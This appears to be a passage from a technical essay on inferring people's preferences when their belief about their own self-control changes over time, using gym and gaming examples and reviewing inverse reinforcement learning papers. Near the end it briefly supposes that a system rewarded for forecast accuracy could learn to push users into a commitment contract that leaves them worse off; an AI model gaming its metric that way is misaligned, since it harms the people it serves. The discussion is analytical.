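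Days are seldom fully independent, because someone who skips Thursday's workout may plan to make up for it on Friday. Suppose the person needs only one workout across the two days. They would go on 29% of Thursdays if β̂ were 0.9 and on 31% if it were 0.7. A system would need thousands of weeks of data to detect this difference, so assuming the wrong β̂ would hardly affect what it inferred from daily attendance.

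### Short records and settled routines

A constant β̂ is also reasonable if the record is too short for the person to learn much. Suppose experience lowers β̂ by 0.01 a month from a starting value of 0.90. After three months it is 0.87, and every choice in the table is unchanged. After sixteen months it is 0.74, and the person chooses differently on the contract and the club.

After a month, Acland and Levy's participants still forecast two to four times as many gym visits as they made, so learning may be slow. But the Munich participants corrected more than two fifths of their forecasting error after a single work session. The number of informative experiences in the record probably matters more than its length. In Kim and colleagues' road-crossing task, each attempt lasts at most 30 seconds, so people have little time to revise their opinion of their self-control.

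After years of the same routine, people's forecasts may have settled, as they do in Heidhues and colleagues' model and apparently among experienced payday borrowers. A settled forecast is evidence that β̂ has stopped changing, but we can't tell the value of β̂ from that alone.

For example, two people may both correctly forecast that they will exercise on 48% of days, one because they have learned their β and the other because they still have a β̂ of 0.9 but overestimate the effort by half. The first would sign the daily contract. The second values the contract at 0.05 a day and staying free of it at 0.21, so they would refuse. A system that treated accurate forecasts as proof of sophistication would expect both to sign, and might conclude from the refusal that the second person cared less about exercise.

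### How much choices can reveal

Fixing β̂ also leaves a system with less to infer, which matters because choices often don't determine even the other unknowns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for people whose relative weighting of two dates changes as the dates approach. They illustrate such preferences with someone who can buy a gym membership, at a cost of 1, and then exercise, at a cost of 16, for a later benefit of 30. The person multiplies the value of anything t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it.

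Softmax choices show only how much better one option is than another in the same situation. Skalse and Abate prove that, under both the naive and the sophisticated rule, two sets of preferences produce identical behaviour exactly when they agree on all these differences. Very different preferences can therefore fit the same behaviour. Someone who liked having a membership but did not find exercise worth the effort could behave exactly like the person in their example.

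| | Wants to exercise but gives in | Likes having the membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Effort of exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 1 |
| Value of buying, to a naive person | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising, without discounting | 14 | −0.5 |

If α is 1, both people buy the membership 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time once they are members. A helpful assistant would encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it could not work out which person it was assisting, however much data it had on these choices. This would be true even if it knew that the person was naive and exactly how they discounted.

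The problem extends beyond this example. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any setting with a limited number of steps, every set of preferences has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour but a different best plan under constant discounting. This holds if the person's weight on the next period, relative to now, differs from the constant rate. In the standard model of present bias, that weight is βδ, compared with δ for someone without the bias, so the result applies whenever β is below 1.

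The system can recover the 16 and the 30 from a naive person's two rates, 73% and 27%, if it already knows that the person is naive and that buying the membership costs them 1. If it doesn't know how naive they are, it has three unknowns and only two rates. Letting naivety change over time adds an unknown every year, and a person usually gives only one yes or no answer a year about membership.

Economists often deal with this by fixing β̂. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) defines perceived present bias (β̂) separately from actual present bias (β), then assumes they are equal. Abbring and colleagues also assume sophistication, and say that their method does not readily extend to partially naive people. They add that Fang and Wang's proof that choices could identify partial naivety, the main one published, was incorrect, although a later study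 did identify it in a three-period model.

Abbring and colleagues find that, even assuming sophistication, datasets of realistic size give a good estimate of βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) concludes that an analyst who sees only when people finish a task can't work out β without hard-to-justify assumptions about their costs.

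Abbring and colleagues suggest looking at whether people are willing to restrict their own future choices. This would be better evidence of present bias, but such choices depend on β̂, so a system that relies on them must consider whether β̂ has changed.

### Where a constant β̂ goes wrong

The expectations of new members and first-time borrowers are likely to change fastest. These people are also deciding whether to join, borrow or commit, so choices that depend on β̂ are common while it is least stable. Most of the later record is daily attendance, which does not depend on β̂. A system could therefore fit years of attendance almost perfectly and still misread the few early choices that are the best evidence of what the person hoped to do.

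A record that spans several years has the same weakness, even if learning is slow. Suppose the club charges 0.31 a day in the first year, and the person joins because their β̂ is 0.9 and they expect to gain 0.317. By the second year, their β̂ is 0.7 and they expect to gain only 0.291. The club cuts its fee to 0.295, but the person doesn't renew.

If b and β̂ are both constant, the person's expected gain is the same in both years, so it can't be above 0.31 in the first and below 0.295 in the second. The system must treat one of the decisions as noise or conclude that the person's wants have changed. If it keeps β̂ at 0.9, it will infer that the benefit they get from exercise has fallen from at least 0.79 to at most 0.77. This small drop is an error, because the person wants to exercise as much as ever and has only become more realistic about how often they will go. An assistant that acted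 on the inference would suggest less exercise, when the person might now welcome a contract.

Pooling people at different stages creates a similar error. If half of a club's customers have a β̂ of 0.9 and half have 0.7, a system that gives everyone the average of 0.8 will predict that all would join at 0.30 a day and none would sign the daily contract. Half will do the opposite, and the system will have to attribute this to differences in what they want.

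The size of such errors depends on the choice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a very slightly wrong assumption about how people choose can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. But the attendance log shows that a badly wrong β̂ can also do no damage. The unused gym membership is closer to the large-error case. If a system wrongly assumes that the naive buyer is sophisticated, it can explain the purchase only by supposing that they enjoy owning a membership, because a sophisticated person would have known that they wouldn't use it.

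## How such a system could model self-awareness that changes

A system could avoid errors like these by jointly inferring what a person wants and how their β̂ changes over time. It would need a rule for how experience alters people's beliefs about themselves. Economists disagree about that rule, and a system with the wrong one can fit a person's record perfectly and still misjudge them.

### What the person would pay for membership

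In the running example, someone who expects to exercise whenever the cost is below β̂b expects to gain b²(β̂ − β̂²/2) a day from a gym membership. They would pay up to that much a day for a membership charged later, because β shrinks the fee and the gain equally. With b at 0.8, this maximum falls from 0.317 a day when β̂ is 0.9 to 0.269 when β̂ is 0.6, while attendance stays at 48%.

Suppose the system estimates both b and β from the person's responses to changing fees, but holds β̂ at 0.9. At first it solves 0.495b² = 0.317 and gets the correct benefit, 0.80. Later it solves 0.495b² = 0.269 and gets 0.74. From attendance of 48%, it then calculates β as 0.48 ÷ 0.74, or 0.65. The system concludes that the person cares less about exercise and has gained self-control, although neither b nor β has changed.

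The mistake would affect the help the person gets. With these figures, the system predicts that they value the daily contract at 0.24 and their freedom at 0.269, so it has no reason to suggest the contract. In fact they now value the contract at 0.30 and would sign it. The mistaken explanation requires the benefit to fall by 8% and β to rise by 9% with no net effect on attendance. A careful analyst would distrust that coincidence, but a system that only looks for the best fit would accept it.

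### Beliefs as a hidden state

The alternative is to include the person's beliefs in the model as a hidden state, something the system can't observe but that affects what it does observe. Let zₜ be the person's beliefs about themselves and the activity just before choice t. Let sₜ be the situation they face, such as a fee, a contract offer or an ordinary morning, and aₜ what they choose. For given values of b and β, the probability of a whole record of choices a and a whole path of beliefs z is

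P(a, z | b, β) = p(z₁) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ, b, β) · p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here p(z₁) is the system's guess about where the person's beliefs start. The middle factor is the observation model, which gives the probability of each choice. The last factor is the update rule, which gives the probability of each new belief after the choice. Summing the product over every possible path of beliefs gives the likelihood of the record, and Bayes' rule then gives joint probabilities for b, β and the path. The standard likelihood that Rawat and Rust describe is also a product of choice probabilities and transition probabilities, but its transitions are between situations the analyst can see.

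Suppose a person is one of Ali's two possible types, with self-control of 0.6 or 0.9, and let z be μ, the probability they give to being the strong type. They start with μ at 0.9, join a club at a fee of 0.29 a day, go on 13 of the next 28 days and then decline to renew at the same fee. If they learn by Bayes' rule, μ has fallen to 0.14 by the time they decide, and membership is worth 0.276 to them. If they never revise their beliefs, it is still worth 0.312. Under the softmax rule with an α of 100, which suits values this small, they decline with a probability of 81% if they have learned and 10% if they haven't. Joining the club and going on 13 days are equally likely either way, so the whole record is about eight times as likely if they learn.

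A loss of interest could explain the refusal too. But someone losing interest would also go less often, while someone who had only become more realistic would keep going on about 48% of days until they left.

In this example the system can calculate μ exactly, because the person learns from the same attendance log that the system has. This changes if the person also remembers how much effort each day would have taken. A strong Doer skips only when the effort is above 0.72, so a person who skips at 0.6 must be weak. μ would stay at 0.9 until the first such day and then drop to zero. About 46% of a weak Doer's skipped days fall below the 0.72 threshold, but the log does not show which ones, so the system has to allow for every possible date of the drop. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian methods that handle such gaps by simulating the hidden quantities along with the unknown preferences.

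### Three rules for how beliefs change

Under the simplest update rule, beliefs never change, as with O'Donoghue and Rabin's partially naive person. Ali's Planner revises β̂ by Bayes' rule. Heidhues and colleagues' person keeps β̂ fixed and revises their view of the activity, for instance by coming to overestimate how much effort exercise takes. The table shows what each rule predicts for the gym-goer after years of going on 48% of days, if β̂ started at 0.9.

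| | No revision | β̂ revised to 0.6 | β̂ fixed, effort overrated by half | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of attendance | 72% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Most they would pay for membership | 0.317 | 0.269 | 0.211 | |
| Sign the daily contract | No | Yes | No | |
| Forecast with a later reward of 0.2 per visit | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast if each visit takes 0.2 less effort | 92% | 68% | 61% | 68% |

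A forecast of ordinary attendance is enough to identify someone who has not revised their beliefs at all. Offering the contract or changing the effort separates the other two people, though the 7-percentage-point gap in the last row would be hard to detect in one person's answers.

The gym-goer's false belief about effort doesn't change their attendance, but the gaming student's false belief about enjoyment raises their playing time from 3 hours a week to 5. Suppose a system is given the student's β and the later harm, and assumes that the student knows how much they like games. It will infer that their enjoyment has risen from 10 to 12, and if it then recommended games, it would make the problem worse. With this update rule, even a record of daily choices can mislead a system about what someone wants.

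### When the wrong rule fits

A system that allows for changing beliefs can still choose the wrong update rule. In the earlier example, the person who really has learned their β has an attendance of 48%, and their top price for membership fell from 0.317 to 0.269. These three facts lead to a different conclusion under each rule.

| Rule the system assumes | Benefit (b) | β | β̂ | Expects them to sign the contract |
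|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision, β̂ known to be 0.9 | 0.80, then 0.74 | 0.60, then 0.65 | 0.9 | No |
| Bayesian revision, now complete | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.9, then 0.6 | Yes |
| Fixed β̂, revised view of effort | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.67 | No |

If learning is complete, the person correctly expects a cut-off of 0.48, so membership is worth 0.48b − 0.115 to them. Setting this equal to 0.269 gives the correct benefit, and the earlier price then gives a starting β̂ of 0.9.

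If the system assumes that the person has come to exaggerate the effort, it can calculate by how much from the fall in price. Overrating every cost by some factor divides the value of membership by the same factor, which here is 0.317 ÷ 0.269, or 1.18. The person's expected cut-off must then be 1.18 × 0.48, or 0.57, and the earlier price implies a benefit of 0.84. This explanation is false, but it fits all three facts exactly, so more data of the same kind would never reveal the error. Offering the daily contract once might, because the two rules give different predictions about whether the person will sign.

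The opposite mistake is easier to detect. Suppose the person exaggerates the effort by half, and their top price falls to 0.211. A system that assumes complete Bayesian learning would infer a benefit of 0.68. But with that benefit, even a fully naive person would never have paid more than 0.23, and this person was once willing to pay 0.317.

A sensible system would therefore consider several rules, give each a starting probability and update it according to how well the rule predicts the record. That helps only if one of the rules is roughly right, and beliefs may change in ways that none of the three covers. Bönisch and König repeatedly asked students in a large university course how much they thought studying paid off. Believed returns rose by about 20% in the run-up to the exam and fell by about the same amount afterwards. They compared students whose exams fell at different times to rule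 out the effect of news that reached everyone. Their explanation is that people adjust such beliefs to help with self-control when it matters most.

A gym-goer training for a race might do the same. If they came to believe that the benefit was 0.96 instead of 0.8, they would go on 58% of days, then drop back to 48% after the race. A system that explained every change in belief by past attendance could not predict either change, and might infer that the person had briefly cared more about their health.

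### Methods for people who are still learning

Computer scientists have built several methods for inferring what someone wants while that person is still learning. The earlier methods mostly concern people or programs that are improving at a task. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watching Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob can work out the aim of the game from how her play changes, and may end up better at it than she is.

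The method assumes that the learner estimates how good each action is, given how they currently play, and then shifts towards the better ones by the softmax rule. An observer can then recover the rewards from two successive versions of the learner's behaviour, apart from differences that never affect the best way to act. In a small grid world, the learner scored −19.7 and then 0.72, while an observer trained on the recovered rewards reached 5.68, the highest score possible. Observers did less well when they saw only samples of behaviour and the learner used a different method. When the learner used one common learning algorithm, observers averaged 3.65 and the learner averaged 3.99.

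This approach works only if behaviour improves, but someone who learns their own present bias may not behave any better. The gym-goer goes on 48% of days both before and after β̂ falls. When behaviour is the same in two successive versions, the method treats it as the best the learner could do, so it would imply that the person wants to skip 52% of days.

Later versions specify the learner's update rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the rewards that best explain each successive change in the learner's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the learner's actions, but assumes that the learner improves in small steps whose size the observer already knows. That is reasonable for a computer program, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for people's beliefs about their self-control, and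 the Munich participants and Acland and Levy's gym-goers seem to have learned at very different speeds.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a machine that helps a person who is finding out what they like. The title refers to a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each round, the person suggests an option, the machine chooses that option or another, and the person sees how good the chosen option was. The machine sees only the suggestions, not how good the options were.

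If the person already knew their preferences and made only occasional slips, the machine could choose whatever they suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Someone who has one bad experience with a good option may stop suggesting it, and a machine that copies their usual choice will never let them try it again. A better machine makes the person try every option now and then. Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn better on their own are not always easier to help. A person who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure learns badly alone, but the machine can infer from each suggestion whether the last outcome was good, which is all it needs to choose as well as any learner could.

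The closest model to one with a hidden β̂ comes from Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. They used records of patients registered between 1995 and 2020 to study how American decisions about liver transplants changed as medical knowledge developed. Each decision matches an organ with a patient based on eight features, such as age and whether the patient is on dialysis. The hidden state is the decision-makers' beliefs about how much each feature matters. The outcomes they learned from are also hidden, so the method alternates between simulating plausible outcomes and beliefs, and improving its estimates of the true rewards and the starting beliefs.

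They offer two versions of the update. One assumes the decision-makers follow Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that beliefs change gradually, with large jumps unlikely. The gradual version would suit a system built without a trusted theory of how people learn about themselves. It could track a β̂ that fell with experience, or a belief that rose before an exam and fell afterwards. *IBCB* (2024) simplifies the calculations for this kind of problem and works without observing the rewards.

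A system could not apply this method directly to self-control. Hüyük and colleagues assume that today's decision doesn't affect later situations, so the decision-maker only has to choose the best option now. β̂ doesn't affect such a choice, so the method would also have to cover forward-looking decisions, such as joining a club. Self-control is easier in one respect, because much of the evidence people learn from is their own behaviour, which the system may also have on record.

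The most recent work, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, concerns what an observer can recover in principle. They first consider a learner whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. They prove that an observer can learn which option this learner prefers but not how much the learner likes the others. For example, someone who always picks the same dish might dislike everything else on the menu or like it just as much.

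The gym-goer does not fit this assumption even if they learn β exactly. Judged by what they want in advance, they could gain 0.32 a day but gain only 0.269, so they lose 0.051 a day for as long as they stay free to choose. These methods are about learning to act well, which is different from learning about one's own self-control.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get stronger results for a learner who chooses by the softmax rule and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can then treat the frequency of each past choice as its softmax probability and infer the rewards, with an average error that shrinks over time. These results don't cover the gaming student, whose estimate of how much they enjoy games moves away from the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the learner omits the limits of human reasoning, which they leave to future work.

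None of these methods models beliefs about oneself. Evans and colleagues' model of temptation includes such beliefs but keeps them fixed. A system for the gym-goer would therefore have to combine their account of planning with a hidden belief that changes over time, like the one in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*.

### More unknowns and the data to pin them down

Adding a hidden belief makes an already difficult inference harder. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that change over time and notes that each new time step adds more ambiguity. It looks for the explanation in which the rewards change as few times as possible. For the gym-goer, this method could wrongly infer a single fall in the benefit of exercise from 0.80 to 0.74.

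A β̂ that drifts gradually also adds an unknown for every period. Choices that depend on β̂ are rare, and between them the system's estimate would mostly reflect its assumption about how fast beliefs drift. The Bayesian rule has far fewer unknowns, since the person's starting beliefs and the attendance log determine the rest, but it relies on a much stronger assumption about how people learn. Pooling data from many people would help estimate a common speed of learning, as long as the system doesn't also assume that they all started with the same beliefs.

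Varying the incentives could remove much of the difficulty. A later reward of 0.2 raises the gym-goer's cut-off by 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, while reducing the effort of a visit by 0.2 raises it by 0.2. Attendance rises by 12 points in the first case and 20 in the second, and the ratio of these increases is β, or 0.6. For small incentives, this works even if costs are not evenly spread, because both changes move the same cut-off. It also works regardless of what the person believes about their future self-control, as long as they feel the day's cost directly. With a β of 0.6, attendance of 48% implies a benefit of 0.8, provided the system knows how costs are spread. The system can then infer a β̂ of 0.9 followed by 0.6 from the two membership prices, without assuming any update rule.

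The immediate incentive must affect people right away. Cash handed over at the gym door can be saved for later, so a shorter journey or an easier class would be a better test. The changes should also be brief, because the gaming student's beliefs shift in response to a lasting change in incentives, and a long trial would mix that shift with the effect the system is meant to measure.

Stated forecasts help check the result. Suppose the person who exaggerates effort by half would now pay only 0.211. A system that knows β and b from the incentives, and assumes the person judges effort correctly, will infer a β̂ of 0.42. This is below their β of 0.6, so they look too pessimistic about their self-control. But someone with that β̂ would forecast going on 33% of days, and this person forecasts 48%. The mismatch shows they are wrong about something other than their self-control. Asking how often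 they would like to go would also help, because they would say 53% of days, while someone who had learned their β would say 80%.

### A system that changes the belief it is estimating

Asking people for forecasts or showing them the system's own forecasts may also change what they believe. If a fitness app tells someone who planned five workouts next week that they will probably do three, it gives them new evidence about themselves. The update rule therefore has to include the system's messages. If uₜ is the message on occasion t, the last factor in the likelihood becomes p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ, aₜ, uₜ).

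Leaving out uₜ would cause the same error as holding β̂ fixed. In Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment, information about past overestimates lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78. In the running example, a fall that large would lower the top price for membership from 0.314 to 0.305. A system that ignored the effect of its own message would then estimate the benefit at 0.79 instead of 0.80. The error is small, but an app might send such messages every week, and the users who took them most seriously would seem to lose interest fastest.

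A message can also change behaviour. If Bénabou and Tirole are right that people keep personal rules partly to protect their faith in their own willpower, someone who learns that the system predicts they will fail has less reason to go. Attendance would then fall towards the forecast, and the system would treat this as confirming its prediction. A hopeful forecast might raise attendance instead. Either way, the system's estimates would partly reflect the effect of its own messages, and that effect couldn't be measured from a record in which everyone received the same ones.

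Judging a system by the accuracy of its forecasts creates another risk. The best forecast for a strong Doer on any day is that they will go. That forecast is wrong on 28% of days if they are free to choose, but always right under the daily contract. A system trained to maximise its accuracy could therefore learn to encourage the contract, even though this person is better off without it.

Chan and colleagues studied what people like, not self-control, but their result suggests a remedy. To help a learner well, an assistant has to create some experiences that the learner would not have chosen. For someone who signed the contract out of pessimism, one such experience could be an occasional fortnight without it, like the subsidised trial that Ali proposes for detecting overcommitment. The person and the assistant would both learn from it.

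A system could estimate the effect of its messages in a similar way, by choosing at random which weeks to send a reminder or a forecast and then comparing later forecasts and membership decisions. It would sometimes have to withhold information that the person might have found useful. The method would also work less well if messages have lasting effects, since what a person learns in a week with a reminder carries over to weeks without one. Randomising across people avoids that problem but estimates only the average effect of a message, not its effect on any one person.
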